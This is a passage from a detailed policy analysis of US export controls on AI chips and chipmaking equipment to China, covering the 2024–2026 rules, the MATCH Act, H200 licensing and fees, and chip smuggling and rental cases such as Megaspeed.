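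The HBM control does not apply to memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor. The combined product is subject to the rules for the processor instead. In December 2024 Nvidia's H20 still needed no licence, so a Chinese company could buy HBM inside an H20 even though it could not buy the memory separately.

### The rest of the December 2024 rule

The same package tightened the equipment controls because China was building up its own toolmakers. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes China's aim as an "independent and controllable" chip industry and links it to a plan for a world-class military by 2049. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies. It left out CXMT, China's largest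 DRAM maker and the best placed to produce HBM domestically.

New foreign direct product rules extended American jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain a chip made with American technology, as nearly all modern machines do. BIS exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and some other partners, trusting those governments to run their own controls. South Korea received no exemption, so the memory rule applied to Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS also stated that a software key, the code that unlocks a licensed program, needs the same permission as the program itself. This matters for chip design software because a customer may already have it installed and only need to renew it.

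BIS's reasons for restricting memory are closer to AI safety researchers' concerns than the reasons it gave in 2022. It wrote that advanced AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. However, an export rule aimed at China addresses the first risk only indirectly, since a non-expert could just as well misuse an American model.

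### TSMC's chips inside Huawei's processors

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, China's leading AI processor, and found a TSMC die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits). US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC told the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei.

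In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that government officials put the quantity at more than two million dies. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, combines two dies, so that would be enough for a million processors. China had obtained the dies from the world's best foundry, so it did not need any restricted machines to make them.

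BIS first responded in November 2024 with an is-informed letter ordering TSMC to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025, it issued a public rule and added Sophgo to the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explains why a foundry could miss such an order. The foundry's contracts may forbid it to study its customers' designs, and even engineers who can see the design file can find it hard to tell how fast the finished chip will be. Under the existing guidance, foundries were to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but BIS had found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

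Under the new rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or better is a restricted AI chip, and that it needs a licence to ship it anywhere in the world. It can overcome the presumption in either of two ways:

- **By the designer.** BIS has approved the company that designed the chip, or the company qualifies as "authorised". An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed partner country, has no parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and gives the foundry information that the foundry passes to BIS. Since 13 April 2026 it must also have applied for approval, and its status lapses 180 days after the application.
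- **By the transistor count.** The finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors, and either the foundry or a packaging company that BIS has approved confirms this. The limit rises in later years for packages without HBM.

This change of method is sensible because a foundry always knows which generation of process it is using, and a company that packages a chip can find out how many transistors it has, whereas both largely have to take the customer's word for its performance. The rule also helps honest foundries, which no longer have to accuse a client of lying before asking for proof. Someone could still set up a respectable-looking chip design company in Taiwan, and BIS itself mentions persistent use of shell companies. The rule has no effect on SMIC, which makes chips in China for Chinese customers.

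### Servicing and older machines

Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, so toolmakers keep staff at their customers' plants to calibrate machines, replace parts and update software. American companies are not allowed to do this work at China's advanced plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, still are, even on machines they can no longer sell there. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that servicing in China brings in as much as a quarter of some allied companies' income.

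Controls that depend on a plant's level of technology leave a second gap. A Chinese company can buy a machine for an older plant, where the rules are looser, and later move it to an advanced one. American lawmakers want to stop SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other companies from doing this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). New subsidiaries present a similar problem because BIS has had to assess them case by case.

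The allies stand to lose substantial sales in China. The country provided 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Tokyo Electron earned more than 40 per cent of its revenue in China in the year to March 2024. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent (IO+, 2026, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*). That is most of what ASML expects to earn in China, so the estimate probably includes lost sales of new machines.

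### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would give allies a deadline to match American equipment controls and have the United States impose them if they did not. A version for the House of Representatives by the Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, sets out this timetable:

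| Days after enactment | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 90 | US agencies identify the key machines and the Chinese plants to restrict |
| 120 | They report to Congress on talks with allies |
| 240 | They certify that every supplier country has matched the controls, or name those that have not; the Commerce Department then extends US controls to the latter's exports |
| 300 | Last possible date, if the Commerce Secretary uses a single 60-day waiver |

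The Senate version gives allies 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension. The maximum of 240 days equals the normal period in the House version.

Allies would have to refuse licences by default for sales of key machines to any buyer anywhere in China. This would cover all immersion DUV machines, including models that Dutch rules do not currently restrict, but would exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China. Allies would also have to restrict nearly all supplies to China's advanced plants, to listed companies such as SMIC and to Chinese toolmakers, and require a licence for servicing.

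American jurisdiction would cover foreign machines that contain any controlled American content or a chip presumed to come from American technology. BIS would also write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain the penalties. If an ally adopted matching controls, the agencies could lift the American ones, but they would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own.

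The House text of the act expires after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the act as making the controls permanent so that no later president could trade them away.

It is unclear whether a servicing ban would stop Chinese production. ChinaTalk cites some experts who believe the affected machines would be out of use within a year. But ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ Chinese engineers in China, and local companies could hire them. Spare parts are harder to replace, especially the lasers in lithography machines. The House text tells the agencies to consider controls on these lasers but does not require any, and a Beijing company is developing its own lasers. China's etching and deposition tools are already close to what advanced chips need. According to IO+, CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC have also bought enough lithography machines for three years of expansion. A ban would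 probably lower output and quality for some years and strengthen Chinese toolmakers in the longer run, as Dassen argues.

The Dutch government objects mainly to being compelled. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told Bloomberg in June that his country also wants to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands but must decide this for itself (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). Critics of the bill add that Washington was asking the Dutch to give up sales while letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. They have a point, since a country that buys the chips has less need of the machines. China's embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

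### The bill on 4 December 2026

The MATCH Act is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Its sponsors then sought to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said his government was still focused on preventing its passage.

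On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include the bill on chipmaking machines in the final defence package, along with two bills on AI chips. Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day that the final version lets toolmakers apply for American permission to service restricted machines, which earlier versions would have banned them from doing. How much this helps ASML depends on how readily officials grant permission.

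Congressional leaders have not released the text of the package, which both chambers must still pass before it goes to the President. If he signs it in December with the 240-day deadline still in it, the Netherlands and Japan will have until August 2027 to match the American controls.

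## The 2025 worldwide licensing rule and the turn to licensed sales in China

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration extended the chip controls to almost every country. The Trump administration dropped the rule before anyone had to comply with it. By the end of the year, President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a processor with nearly seven times the computing power of the H20.

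### A licence for the whole world

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on 13 January 2025. Earlier rules had listed the countries for which an exporter needed a licence. The new one created a worldwide requirement, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains, and then relaxed it by group:

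| Group | Members | Treatment of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | no licence for buyers with headquarters in the group |
| Middle group | most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | licence, with a cap for each country |
| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | licence, presumption of denial |

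BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), a measure it had introduced in 2023. Each middle-group country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap equaled about 49,900 H100s. Officials would presume approval until a country reached its cap and refuse applications after that. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its cap.

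Fifty thousand H100s could have trained a frontier model of the day. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is typical of large training runs, they would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations per second and reach a total of 10^26 operations in just under two months. But a country would have had to commit its entire three-year allowance to one project, when American companies were already building clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

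Two kinds of purchase did not count towards the caps. The first was small imports. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, which covered most universities and small companies. The second was purchases by data-centre operators with advance approval. An approved operator from a close partner country could build in the middle group if it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. American operators also had to keep half of their computing power in the United States. Operators from the middle group could get approval for one country at a time, up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. The easiest way for a country like Malaysia to get a large data centre was therefore to let Microsoft or Amazon build it.

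### The first control on model weights

The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. Under a new classification number, 4E091, a developer needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. A foreign direct product rule extended this to weights produced abroad with American chips. BIS exempted models with published weights and let companies from the partner countries move weights fairly freely outside the embargoed group. The control did not apply to customers who only used a model over a network, because they received no weights.

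A licence requirement does not stop theft, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached security standards to the data-centre approvals. It gave companies a year, instead of the usual 120 days, to meet some of its conditions (BIS, 2025).

The White House warned of dangers familiar to AI safety researchers, saying that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would protect against "the national security risks associated with AI" while sharing the benefits with partners, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

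The weights control fits these reasons well, because anyone who copies a dangerous model can use it. The country caps fit them less well, because a person who wants help with a pathogen needs only enough chips to run a model, and 1,700 H100s is far more than that. The caps make more sense as a way to influence where the largest training runs would take place. Officials worried that rich Gulf states with cheap energy would attract the next generation of data centres, and that Chinese companies would use them.

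### Objections and repeal

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" on the day it came out. According to Semafor, the company argued that the rule would do nothing for American security and would waste the country's technological advantage. Nvidia stood to lose sales, but its criticism of the rule's breadth was fair, because the rule applied to many countries that nobody had accused of helping China.

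The middle group included 17 of the European Union's 27 members. The European Commission replied the same day that European purchases were an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk. Poland, a NATO member, also protested. Microsoft might have gained from the preference for American operators, but it still asked the new administration to remove the country caps, arguing that customers who could not count on American chips would turn to Chinese ones.

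On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, BIS said it would withdraw the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the agency told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. BIS said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Trump was visiting the Gulf that week. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Biden cap would have allowed it about 50,000 H100s over three years.

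The replacement took eighteen months, and the unenforced rule stayed in the regulations until a new regulation repealed it, effective 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the weights control, the exception for small orders and the approval scheme for data centres. The new regulation deals mainly with rented computing power, and it brought back licences for parts of the old middle group, including Singapore and the Emirates. By then the Commerce Department had restricted a model by other means, through its June order to Anthropic.

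### The H20 and the 15 per cent payment

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to fit within the 2023 limits. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its links to other chips, strengths that the 2023 test did not measure. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

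Three months later, in July, the administration reversed itself. Nvidia said officials had assured it that it would get licences. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

The government granted the licences in August, and in exchange Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips. AMD's was the MI308, which was similar to Nvidia's. Trump told reporters that he had asked Nvidia for 20 per cent and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

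The US government had little to collect. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia in July to answer questions about supposed backdoors in the H20, and in August they steered state-backed buyers away from it. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that many contracts fell through as a result. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, so the government's 15 per cent share would be about $7.5 million.

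### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that 25 per cent would go to the United States. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100, which had been off limits to China since 2022, but has more memory and reads it about 40 per cent faster. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

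BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. The H200 stayed on the control list, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the review policy for certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, and AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies at about 20,900 and 6,000.

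An exporter that wants this treatment must meet several conditions:

- **American supply.** The exports must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- **Volume.** The combined TPP sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of what the company has shipped to American customers, counting only chips of the same model and starting from that model's first American sale.
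- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must check samples from every shipment, inside the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says.
- **Customers.** The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own customers, and list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Military users and weapons programmes may not have the chips or remote access to them.

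The volume limit depends on past American sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. As American buyers switch to newer chips, the allowance for the H200 will stop growing. BIS also says in its summary that a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so Nvidia cannot sell a new chip designed for China on these terms.

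The laboratory tests can show what a chip is but not how the buyer will use it. For that, BIS relies on statements that the exporter collects from a Chinese company, and American inspectors need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit the site. In 2022, BIS argued that exporters could no longer tell Chinese civilian buyers from military ones. It now asks exporters to certify whether a buyer is civilian or military, and does not explain in the rule what has changed.

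BIS applied the new policy only to chips going from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Alibaba can therefore get a case-by-case review for a data centre in Hangzhou, but an application for one it runs in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial.

Under one license condition, an exporter selling to a company that rents out computing power must verify that the company will not pass weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. The abandoned 2025 rule would also have controlled model weights, but those of the most advanced American models, wherever they went. The license condition covers Chinese models of any size, but only if they are trained on licensed chips that the buyer rents out.

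### Whether the government may charge for an export

The 15 per cent payment raised two legal problems. The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters under this clause because the charge depended on the value of the cargo rather than on how much the exporter used the port. A payment set as a share of revenue has the same defect. The 2018 export control act also forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application.

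Nvidia and AMD could not sell without the government's permission, so it is hard to accept the administration's best defence, which is that they agreed to pay and nobody imposed a tax. But a legal challenge would need someone willing and able to bring it. Nvidia preferred paying to losing the market, and the export control act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary grounds for suing a federal agency.

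For the H200 the administration used a tariff. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on imports of certain AI chips under a trade law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The duty applies to chips in two narrow technical bands (Mondaq, 2026). The first includes the H200 and covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second includes the MI325X and covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. Chips for large American data centres, research, startups and some other domestic uses are exempt.

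The tariff works together with the export rule, which requires an American laboratory to test the H200 before it goes to China. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, so Nvidia could otherwise have shipped it directly to China. Because of the testing requirement, the chip must enter the United States, where the importer owes the tariff.

The Constitution allows taxes on imports, so the duty is easier to defend legally than the 15 per cent payment. A challenger could still argue that it is effectively an export tax, since an H200 that stays in the country will usually be exempt. It is also strange to tax these imports as a threat to national security when they enter the country only because another national security rule requires it.

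Legal or not, either charge gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. The published rules do not commit the money to enforcement or to any other way of reducing risk.

### What reached China

On 24 February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). By then, licences were only one of the obstacles to these sales.

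In November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, took the unusual step of publishing the licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The approvals included 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and similar numbers of AMD chips for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The records marked the approved orders as not shipped, information that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dates to 11 May.

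If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have equalled roughly 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. They amount to about eighteen times the Biden administration's three-year cap for Poland. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which all received approvals, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* (2026). The list does not itself ban exports, but two departments of the same government judged these companies very differently.

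Deliveries had begun by the summer. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that H200 exports had so far been minimal (The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. It announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them (Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)).

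China's own government is the most likely explanation. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. One source in the report, which CNA carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, said that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they might let in fewer than 200,000 altogether, for training models, and wanted finished models to run on Chinese processors.

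These numbers are hard to reconcile. Even at a low price of $20,000 a chip, 600,000 H200s would have brought in $12 billion, five times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the two anonymous sources for the stockpile may have been wrong.

Sales were low because the Chinese government held back, even though the companies wanted the chips. The companies had applied for millions, and by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead attributed the low sales to "a paucity of orders" as China built up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

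### Whether dependence is worth the compute

The administration mainly argues that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's software platform, CUDA. If Chinese companies can buy good Nvidia chips, they have less reason to rewrite those programs for Huawei's processors. Huawei then earns less and has fewer users to find faults in its software, so it improves more slowly. Nvidia also has more money to spend on its next generation of chips, which stays in America. Tom's Hardware reports that officials came to believe these sales could slow China's push for independence as long as they withheld Blackwell. Kessler said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

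Huang has made a version of this case since 2023. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he argued that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. He said America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The 50 per cent limit is consistent with this priority. The policy returns to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022.

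Opponents reply that China's greatest shortage is computing power, and that selling it chips eases that shortage immediately in return for an uncertain later benefit. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress in January 2026 that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)). Two leading Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, noted that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications". They argued that licensing them went against the export control act's policy of restricting goods that add significantly to another country's military potential (Office of Rep. Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*). However, that policy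 applies only if the exports also harm American national security, and the administration denies that they do.

The two sides disagree most about what limits Huawei. If it has spare capacity and too few customers, each H200 sold in China may replace a Huawei chip, and the dependence argument holds. But if Huawei can sell every chip it makes, each H200 adds to China's total. The evidence favours the second view. Kessler himself estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and its suppliers have trouble getting the machines and memory they need. By May 2026, BIS had approved more than four times as many chips as Kessler's upper estimate.

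The argument is stronger on software. Engineers who train models on Nvidia chips keep writing for CUDA, even if Huawei sells everything it can make. Chinese buyers also still want American hardware. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price.

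But the Chinese government also recognizes this dependence and is working to prevent it. Its officials have considered making companies buy Chinese processors as a condition of importing H200s, which would protect Huawei's sales whatever Washington allows. American policy has also given them good reason to worry about relying on American chips. A Chinese company that had planned around the H20 would have lost its supply in April 2025, regained it in July and then faced warnings from its own government in August. Dependence is useful to the United States mainly because the United States could cut off the supply, but each cutoff gives Chinese buyers more reason to switch.

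On balance, refusing these sales looks better, at least for chips as powerful as the H200. Many in Congress agree, and on 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict them, against the White House's wishes (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). Lau and colleagues report that an updated version, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and that its supporters tried in November to attach it to the annual defence bill.

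## Smuggling, rented computing power and chip tracking

The licensing records Mast published cover only the chips that companies asked permission to sell to China. Chinese developers have also obtained American chips, or access to them, without a licence. Smugglers bring chips in through third countries, Chinese companies buy them through subsidiaries abroad, and developers rent time on chips in foreign data centres. Smuggling was always illegal. The rule on subsidiaries became unclear in 2025, and American officials tolerated most renting until November 2026.

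### Smuggling through third countries

A smuggler usually buys servers in the name of a company outside China, then sends them on with false papers. Tom's Hardware points out that chips become much harder to trace once a manufacturer has built them into servers.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published the best-known estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China in June 2025 with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Nobody records successful smuggling, so they inferred the number from indirect evidence such as press reports of individual deals.

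A month later, the Financial Times found from sales contracts and company filings that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20. At $30,000 to $60,000 a chip, that would be about 17,000 to 33,000 chips, which is consistent with the think tank's range but does little to narrow it.

A count of the world's AI chips gives a loose upper limit on the number smuggled. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these are probably in ordinary data centres, but they could easily include a few hundred thousand smuggled chips.

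Prosecutors have caught only a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s, perhaps 5,000 chips. Prosecutors said workers in a related scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion of them. Prosecutors allege that the group set out dummy servers for inspectors to count. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that went on to Malaysia.

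BIS is small for this work. Until 2026 it had about $191 million a year and fewer than 600 staff to run export controls on all kinds of civilian goods. The servers in the Super Micro case cost about thirteen times that annual budget. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer to check on buyers throughout Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026.

### Purchases by overseas subsidiaries

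Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send restricted chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its worldwide licensing system. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, an exporter could argue that it no longer needed a licence to send those chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

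A year later, an unsigned paper dated Friday 29 May circulated in Washington with the warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened", according to a Reuters report in The Star, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). On Sunday 31 May, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS explained that the non-enforcement policy did not cover chips for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

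BIS was probably right about the law, since the requirement was older than the rule BIS had abandoned. But it also told data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice. This spared companies that had misread the rules in good faith, but it also left any wrongly sold chips in service. A BIS spokesperson promised to enforce the controls "rigorously" (Quartz, 2026). Nobody outside the government knows how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during that year.

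### Renting chips abroad

A developer in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia, upload a program and data, train a model there and download the weights without any chip entering China. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity as a service "would not be subject to the EAR", the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's client note, quotes this advice.

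The business of renting out computing power to Chinese companies grew quickly after the 2022 controls. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The article also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has not allowed Blackwell sales to China, so if he is right, the companies must have smuggled the chips or obtained them through subsidiaries or rentals.

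The United States has more control over rented chips than smuggled ones. The owner knows who is paying and can end the contract, and American officials can pressure the owner. But officials cannot take back a model the customer has trained and downloaded.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, began as part of a Chinese gaming business. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, a total Bloomberg calculated from trade records, and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The Information reported that Nvidia had introduced Alibaba to the business in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*.

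Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia and took a claim on some of their assets as security. An anonymous source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* gave the figure and called such prepayments common in the industry. The renting itself appeared lawful under BIS's advice at the time, but American officials became suspicious because Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold.

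An investigation into Megaspeed began in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). American and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed's premises that year. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. A Commerce spokesman told the newspaper that the department had followed proper procedure, Lau and colleagues note. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but had not charged Megaspeed by late November 2026.

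The case became a political scandal that month, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless, and no court has tested it. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had still not added Megaspeed to the Entity List. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days.

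BIS listed Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on 23 November. Exporters now need a licence to send them any goods under US jurisdiction, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and promised to contest it.

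Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, questioned how much the listing would achieve. BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends an Entity List ban to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. McGuire argued that Megaspeed could therefore still buy Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS rejected this reading. BIS seems to be right about advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide. Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker chips made abroad.

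The delay is harder to defend. Megaspeed had known of the investigation since at least the 2025 visit, so officials had little reason to hold back the listing to avoid alerting the company, as they sometimes do with suspects. Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing. A general freeze on new listings may partly explain the delay. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June that the administration was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

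Other governments have had to work around these hesitations. Singapore is conducting its own investigation into AI chip deals and said in November that it had received only "limited" help from the United States despite repeated requests. Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

### The rule of November 2026

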